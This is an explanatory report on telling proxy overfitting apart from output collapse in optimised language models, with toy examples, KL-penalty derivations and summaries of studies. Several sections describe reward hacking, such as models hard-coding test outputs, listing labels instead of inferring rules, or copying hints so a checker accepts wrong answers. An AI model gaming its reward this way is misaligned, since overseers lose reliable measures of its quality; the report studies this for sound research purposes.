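# Distinguishing proxy overfitting from output collapse in optimised language models

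## What are the two failures, and how do they differ?

Proxy overfitting and output collapse are two ways a language model can fail when developers optimise it for a measurable score. In proxy overfitting, the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, and the model's answers stay about as varied as before. In output collapse, the model keeps repeating a few answers, whether or not they are good. The score can rise smoothly in both cases. Researchers often treat the two as one problem, partly because their names overlap and partly because both can occur in a single training run. They need different fixes, however, because rewarding varied answers does not close gaps in a test suite, and closing those gaps may not restore lost variety.

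### Policy, proxy and true quality

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The *policy* is the model being optimised, viewed as this probability distribution, and the *reference model* is the same model before optimisation. The *proxy* is the score that developers optimise. *True quality* is what they want the proxy to measure, such as correctness on the intended task. They need a proxy because they can rarely observe true quality on every response.

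In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then adjust the policy's weights so that its responses score higher on the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares the response with a known solution or runs its code against tests, then returns 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights.

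To track how far optimisation has moved the policy, researchers use the KL divergence. For a single prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response y under the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model seldom gave. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. KL divergence measures distance and nothing else. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can drift a long way without any change in proxy or true quality, while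 a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a good deal.

### Two axes and four runs

Optimisation normally raises the proxy score. In proxy overfitting, true quality fails to rise with the score, though the policy's outputs remain largely as varied as before. Output collapse is a loss of that variety, whether or not true quality has improved.

A small example shows all the combinations. A prompt has ten possible answers, or *solution modes*, each a class of responses that differ only in wording. Three are correct, and the checker accepts them. It also accepts three wrong answers (*accepted errors*) and rejects the other four. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.1, so its acceptance rate is 0.6 and its correctness is 0.3. Four optimisation runs each raise the acceptance rate to 0.9.

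| Policy | Three correct answers | Three accepted errors | Four rejected answers | Acceptance | Correctness | Effective number of answers | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 | – |
| Run 1 | 0.2 each | 0.1 each | 0.025 each | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.6 | none |
| Run 2 | 0.1 each | 0.2 each | 0.025 each | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.6 | proxy overfitting |
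| Run 3 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.1 each | 0.025 each | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | output collapse |
| Run 4 | 0.1 each | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.025 each | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 | both |

The effective number of answers is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. For run 1 the sum is 3 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.025² = 0.1525, and 1/0.1525 is about 6.6. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over k answers has an effective number of k. Ecologists call this the inverse Simpson index, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) applies the same formula only to a model's correct responses.

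In run 1, acceptance rose by 0.3 and all of the gain came from correct answers, which is what a developer hopes for. In run 2, acceptance also rose by 0.3, but all of the gain came from wrong answers that were accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong the *hacked share*. It starts at one half, then falls to one third in run 1 and rises to two thirds in run 2.

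Most of the drop in the effective number from 10 to 6.6 comes from the checker making rejected answers less likely, as intended, rather than from collapse. With the four rejected answers at a probability of 0.025 each, an even spread over the six accepted answers would give only 7.3. Runs 1 and 2 therefore keep about nine tenths of the variety that was still available.

Runs 1 and 2 have the same acceptance, diversity and KL divergence from the reference model (about 0.28 nats). They differ only in which three of the six accepted answers took the larger share, and the checker gives all six the same verdict. Without another way to find out which answers are correct, nobody can tell the success from the failure. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this, even for a training record that includes the policy's probabilities and gradients. Runs 1 and 3 are much easier to tell apart because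 the effective number falls from 6.6 to 2.5, which an observer can calculate from the outputs without knowing whether any of them is correct.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its successive training stages. On a creative-writing task, the two fully trained versions lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, but a separate language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. This result resembles run 3, though an AI judge is itself a proxy.

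An example closer to run 4 comes from OpenAI's early work on summarisation. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* reproduces samples from a policy that OpenAI had deliberately optimised too far against a reward model for summary quality. The policy wrote nearly every summary to the same odd template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

### The names in use

Researchers usually call the quality failure *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues use the term for optimising against a learned proxy so far that it hinders the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Run 2 would not meet this stricter definition, because correctness stayed flat rather than falling. Proxy overfitting is a broader term that covers both the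 plateau and the decline.

*Reward hacking* is the more common name, and it is harder to define. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this condition, because if every stochastic policy is allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. The checker in the example is hackable, because a policy that always gave the same accepted error would have an acceptance of 1 and a correctness of 0. Yet run 1 used that checker and doubled its correctness. Hackability is a property of the score, so it makes proxy overfitting possible but does not show that a given run has suffered it.

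Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always end in a decline in true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised many proxies in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The environments and rewards were artificial, so we can't use this figure to predict how often the same thing happens in language models.

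A definition of reward hacking also needs a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the proxy was a reasonable stand-in to begin with, and that there is some threshold of true reward below which the behaviour counts as hacking. The two-axis scheme sets this threshold at the reference model's quality, which is 0.3 in the example. This is simple but a little crude, because a run that raised acceptance from 0.6 to 0.9 and correctness from 0.3 to 0.31 would not count as hacking, although nearly all of its apparent progress would be false.

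*Goodhart's law* is the general adage behind these terms, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, a statistical regularity tends to "collapse" under pressure. "Collapse" there refers to the breakdown of the relation between a measure and the thing it stood for, not to a narrowing of a model's outputs.

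Output collapse is usually called *mode collapse*, a term from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* applies it to language models that show "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, OpenAI's davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42. Its instruction-following successor, text-davinci-002, was strongly biased toward 97. The post originally attributed this to RLHF, but it now opens with a correction that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. This is a good reason to use the term for the shape of a distribution without implying a cause.

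Some writers treat output collapse as a form of proxy overfitting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists mode collapse among the manifestations of reward hacking in image generators. This classification fits run 4 but not run 3, where the outputs narrowed and correctness doubled. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes the two failures more clearly. It argues that collapsed outputs can each score highly on every measured dimension, so no metric computed one output at a time will reveal the problem.

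### A noisy score and a wrong score

The word "overfitting" needs some defence, because Lambert distinguishes it from the failure described here, which he calls overoptimisation, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples, so its accuracy on the same task rises on the training data and falls on held-out data. In overoptimisation, according to Lambert, the policy gets better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but "the metric itself was never quite right".

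The distinction is sound, but statistical overfitting can still occur in the reward model. Developers train this model on a limited number of human comparisons, some of them mistaken, and it learns accidents of that sample along with real preferences. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses "reward overfitting" for the reward model's loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons, which can begin after one pass through the training data. It uses "reward overoptimization" for the later rise and fall of true reward as the policy trains against that model. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the real target is performance beyond it.

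More data of the same kind helps against noise but does not fix a flaw. Aouad and colleagues find that when the reward model is trained on more comparisons, a policy can move further from the reference model before it stops improving. Moya and colleagues cite an example of a flaw from inductive reasoning, where a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example instead, and the checker accepted this because it tested only whether the labels were correct. This error does not come from noise, so averaging over more data would not remove it. Human labels can have the same defect, as when labellers prefer a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

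Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Errors peculiar to one model can produce such a gap, so the experiment picks up this kind of noise. It would miss many flaws, however, because a bias common to both halves of the data, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers, would raise both scores together and leave no gap.

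A reward model usually has both kinds of error, and Lambert calls it an open question which of them causes the failures that developers see. Both raise the proxy score without improving true quality, and both leave the variety of the policy's outputs much the same. This report therefore calls both proxy overfitting.

### When narrowing does no harm

Whether a fall in diversity is a loss depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks by what counts as a meaningful difference between two responses. For "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", no difference is meaningful, so a model should give the same answer every time. For "Name one Spanish-speaking country", different correct answers are meaningfully different. A maths problem allows different methods but only one result, and a story can vary in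 plot or setting.

In the ten-answer example, a perfect policy that split its probability evenly among the three correct answers would have an effective number of 3, close to the 2.5 of the collapsed runs. The effective number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many good answers there are. More variety is not necessarily better, either. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a model trained only for diversity can earn its reward with irrelevant, malformed or superficially different responses.

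Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate harmless narrowing from harmful narrowing by measuring diversity across all the sampled outputs and across only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, 83.4% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%, and the rest of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing.

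Even on questions with a single right answer, narrowing can do harm if developers sample many times and take a majority vote or keep any attempt that passes. On the school-maths test GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 samples from the fully trained models had barely more variety of meaning than one. When the first attempt is wrong, the other 15 may therefore add very little.

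## How can a score rise while quality does not?

In run 2 of the opening example, acceptance rose but correctness did not. This is harder to observe in a real language model, because somebody has to know the true quality of the responses at every stage of training, and human judgements are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

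### A gold model and its proxies

The researchers defined true quality as the score from a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to measure how quality changed during optimisation.

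The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and R is the average gold score, set to zero at the reference model. The coefficient α sets how quickly quality improves, and β sets how quickly the improvement diminishes. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and can change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on.

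The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 (round numbers for illustration, not fitted values). The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 samples, and the gold score there is 1.25. With 60,000 samples, about 43 times as many, d is about 3.16 and the gold score drops to 1.16, so the chosen answer is slightly worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

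Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the curve correctly predicted the results at larger n. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning curve near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality took longer to decline. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

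Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how far the two methods have optimised. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, hoping to keep the policy where the proxy is reliable. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on quality was about the same as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

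Noise in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the noise varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model might learn to favour length and would keep doing so after extra length stopped helping.

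One of the paper's sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples, according to the proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). This is the expected failure. But the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too, and the experiment treats its mistakes as correct scores. In a forum discussion of the results, leogao, the paper's first author, distinguishes errors on unfamiliar responses, errors in fitting the preference data, and the gap between that data and what people want, which the experiment leaves out.

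### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. They argue that the best gold gain a developer can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed.

The derivation treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy limited to K nats cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. The data impose a separate limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. (The full version also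 allows for the fact that only some of these responses will suit a given prompt.) The smaller limit applies, so it makes sense to let K grow at the same rate as log M.

This is a discouraging rate. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each proxy, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to tell which fits better, and it did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage when the labels were free of noise. These results show that returns to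 more data diminish very quickly, but the exact form of the law is less certain.

The new law also describes a ceiling and does not replace the earlier curves. In the proof, the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so extra KL divergence leaves the gold score flat. The gold score can fall only when the proxy's errors are actively misleading. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. They did not include policy training, during which a model can drift in ways that neither procedure captures.

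### Training directly on preferences

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred response in each pair more strongly than the reference model does. Overoptimisation can still occur. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall when they used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the results to human-written summaries.

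With a loose limit on KL divergence, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The reinforcement learning curve above fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the logarithm. IPO, one of the related methods, was less prone to the problem and showed little or no decline with the largest model.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. The training loss is then minimised whenever the first two are equally likely relative to the reference model. A policy can achieve this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving nearly all its probability to the third response, which nobody judged.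 The policy is its own reward model here, and it is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, just as a separate reward model is.

### When a checker accepts wrong answers

RLVR uses pass-or-fail checkers. If the checker never rejects a correct response, as Moya and colleagues assume, the share of responses that are correct is p(1 − q), where p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacked. In run 2, p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and q rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so correctness starts at 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 and ends at 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.

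During training, correctness changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p \;-\; p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The first term is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more responses. The second is the correctness lost because a growing share of accepted responses are wrong. Acceptance therefore rises while correctness falls whenever $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$ and $\dot p > 0$. For the whole of run 2, the gain is the average of 1 − q times the rise in p, or 5/12 × 0.3 = 0.125. The loss is the average of p times the rise in q, or 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125. They cancel exactly. If the hacked share had ended any higher than two thirds, correctness would have dropped.

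To find out what pushes the hacked share up, Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth movement of the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises acceptance fastest. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses respectively, with a length equal to the rate of increase. The hacked share grows exactly when

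$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is the *hack bias*. Training reinforces the accepted responses that the policy already produces, so it pushes harder toward errors when more of those responses are errors. This term is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share if the directions stay the same.

The first term is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. A change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. For example, a coding model might become better at producing the outputs that a test suite expects. This favours correct programs over rejected ones, but it favours programs that hard-code those outputs most of all. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts the hack bias.

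If a policy has one independent adjustable weight for each of the three groups, the leakage is −1 and the squared length is 2, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one half. The reference model in the opening example has q exactly equal to one half. Trained this way, it would keep a hacked share of one half and reach a correctness of 0.45 when acceptance reached 0.9. Run 2 therefore requires some further link between the accepted errors and whatever training reinforces. Neural networks have many such links because every response depends on the same parameters.

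In small simulated tasks, Moya and colleagues found that the results depended on the initial hacked share. When it was 0.1, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct.

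This test was designed to make the model fail. The hint offered an easy wrong answer, and the model's initial training had included as many accepted errors as correct responses. The result shows how far the process can go but gives little evidence of how often it happens in practice. It may not be a pure case of proxy overfitting, since copying a hint gives the same answer every time. The checker's verdicts could not have revealed the problem, and the remedy tested relies on audits.

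### Why variety can survive

A policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model without its outputs becoming much less varied if many different responses score well because of that flaw. Reward models often give higher scores to long answers or a confident tone, and many different responses can be long or sound confident.

Suppose that the reference model gives 2,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, half of them in a confident tone. The proxy adds 2 points for confidence, which does not affect true quality. Developers maximise the proxy score minus the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score) and rescales the results to sum to one. The confident share rises from 50% to 88%, and the average proxy score rises by 0.76, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. The effective number of responses falls from 2,000 to about 1,270.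 A policy that always sounded confident would still have 1,000.

Optimisation doesn't change the relative probability of two responses with the same proxy score, so it moves probability toward the confident responses as a group without reducing the variety among them. But if only one response had the flaw, the policy could exploit it fully only by repeating that response.

Real training does not follow this ideal solution exactly. leogao reports, from experience and without data to hand, that entropy typically falls at a roughly constant rate during reinforcement learning. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. If he is right, some loss of variety is normal whether or not the policy is exploiting a flaw, so "largely preserved" is a matter of degree.

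### Rare responses with enormous scores

A policy can also raise its average score while leaving nearly all its behaviour unchanged. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

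For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so that errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses. If the policy produces these responses once in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference model, the average proxy score rises by at least about 10 (0.001 × 10,000), while the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. The same rise requires even less divergence if the policy produces more extreme responses less often. If the chance of an error larger than t were instead e^(−t), the same change would require about 10 nats, because the policy would have to produce astronomically unlikely responses once in a thousand.

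As long as true quality is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because a policy this close to the reference model can't be much better on average. Diversity hardly changes either, since 999 in 1,000 responses still come from the old distribution. This is an extreme form of proxy overfitting, and a limit on KL divergence would not prevent it.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to produce a different kind of policy. They do expect trouble if the error is heavy-tailed and developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because the policy could then raise its proxy score more by producing extreme responses than by improving quality. If error and quality are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise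 true quality without bound. In practice, error and quality are probably not independent.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed on text generated by a chat model, though its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 in reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. A pass-or-fail checker cannot produce heavy-tailed rewards, because its reward never exceeds 1. The argument is best read as a warning about future rewards with no upper limit, and as a reason not to credit the KL penalty alone for the success of RLHF so far.

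### Penalising one flaw can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting one flaw in a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another. For example, developers may penalise length after noticing that a policy is exploiting the reward model's preference for long answers. But the features that a reward model wrongly favours tend to be correlated with each other and partly informative about quality. Removing the reward for length leaves the other features in place, and they become the easiest way to raise the score.

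The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). Under the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

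Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But a shorter response also has less room for caveats and for working out the answer, which might explain some of the effect even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher.

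Other length corrections have had similar problems. When Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO, the policy still overoptimised, possibly more severely. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that almost eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length on one benchmark, reducing it from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters for training, because responses to the same prompt compete for reward.

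Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and one that merely moves the bias can give identical results on such a set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. The outcome depends on what the policy writes after optimisation, which varies with the reference model. Developers therefore need to optimise policies against both the original and the corrected reward model, then compare the policies' true quality and other habits, such as confidence and flattery. Of the 30 published studies of bias correction they surveyed, 12 reported better quality in the optimised policy with no sign of a decline, but none measured enough other habits to rule out that the bias had moved.

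## Why do outputs lose variety even when the reward is right?

Output collapse can occur even when the score is correct, whereas proxy overfitting starts from a flaw in the score. A checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one gives the maximum score both to a policy that spreads its probability over ten correct answers and to a policy that repeats one of them. Whether the outputs narrow therefore depends on other parts of the training process, including the KL penalty, how the policy learns from its own samples, and the data the model saw before reinforcement learning began.

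### The best policy under a KL penalty

When developers use a KL penalty, they train the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here R(y) is the reward for response y, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two sums gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda},$$

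where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* sum to one. The term λ log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so π* is the single best policy. The example of the confident tone in the last section used this rule with λ = 1.

Z cancels when we compare two responses, a and b:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\lambda}.$$

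Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer nine times as often as another. The table shows the odds between the two answers under the best policy, first when both earn the same reward and then when the rarer one earns 0.1 more.

| Penalty strength λ | Equal rewards (common : rare) | Rarer answer scores 0.1 higher (common : rare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 : 1 | 8.1 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 : 1 | 3.3 : 1 |
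| 0.046 | 9 : 1 | about 1 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 : 1 | about 1 : 2,450 |
| 0.001 | 9 : 1 | about 1 : 3 × 10⁴² |

With equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 whatever the penalty. If the rarer answer scores 0.1 higher and λ = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which turns odds of 9 to 1 against that answer into odds of about 2,450 to 1 in its favour. If the common answer scores 0.1 higher instead, its odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 198,000 to 1. Both answers remain likely only when λ is close to or above the break-even value, which is the reward difference divided by the natural logarithm of the original odds (here 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046).

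GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, confirmed the break-even formula in a small simulation with two good responses, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted that the preferred response would switch at a penalty strength of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. The researchers conclude that developers commonly choose settings for which the best policy is already narrow, so we should expect collapse when training succeeds. These settings are a weak penalty (they call 0.001 common) and equal rewards for correct answers that the reference model gives at very different rates. In both the 2025 and ICLR 2026 versions, they hedge the claim slightly by writing that such settings "tend to" produce concentrated targets.

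The description of collapse as "designed" fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. When rewards differ slightly, a weak penalty lets the policy concentrate on the highest-reward answer far more than the reference model did. This can happen even if the reward is accurate, because an answer that is only slightly better will receive nearly all the probability. When rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward response to be likely. But if the reference model favours one correct answer over another by 9 to 1 and the trained policy does too, training has not reduced the variety among correct answers.

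Reversing the KL penalty does not even out the odds between equally rewarded responses. The usual penalty, *reverse* KL, measures the divergence of the policy from the reference model, while *forward* KL measures the divergence of the reference model from the policy. With a forward penalty, the best policy gives response y a probability of λπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. Two responses with the same reward have the same denominator, so their odds again stay at 9 to 1. Many researchers have hoped that forward KL would avoid collapse, because reverse KL is usually thought to favour one peak of a distribution and forward KL to cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting very simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A language model is flexible enough to match several peaks under either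 divergence.

### How an early lead grows

Perfect training would end at the best policy, but actual training moves toward it in steps, and each step depends on which responses the policy produces. In a typical RLVR run, the policy generates a group of responses to a prompt, the checker scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. If one correct answer turns up nine times as often as another, training reinforces it about nine times as often. That makes it more common in the next group, and the cycle repeats.

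A simple model shows how far this goes. Give each possible answer its own adjustable weight, and let training raise the acceptance rate p as directly as possible, with no KL penalty. The odds between two correct answers then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = (1-p)\,\bigl(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever a is more probable than b and wrong answers still have some probability. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 for two correct answers and 0.5 for one wrong answer. By the time its accuracy reaches 99%, the odds between the correct answers have grown from 9:1 to about 80:1. A smaller lead grows more slowly. Over the same rise in accuracy, a 55:45 split becomes about 71:29.

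If training continues indefinitely in this model, the leading correct answer ends up with all the probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*, call this a structural consequence of maximising expected reward. Liv d'Aliberti and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, attribute it to the optimisation instead. Once every response is correct, they note, any division of probability among the correct answers earns the same reward, so the reward does not favour the collapsed policy. Both groups describe the same feedback and disagree largely about what to call the cause.

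A mode that has become rare is hard to recover. If its probability is 1%, a group of 16 responses includes it only about 15% of the time, and the policy gets no direct reinforcement for it from the other groups. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to the mode's weight also shrinks towards zero as its probability does.

The model leaves out much of what happens in real training. In a real network, the same parameters affect every answer, so reinforcing one answer can raise or lower the probability of others. Training also takes finite steps based on small samples, so chance in the early groups can determine which answer becomes more likely than the rest.

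### Measuring variety among correct answers

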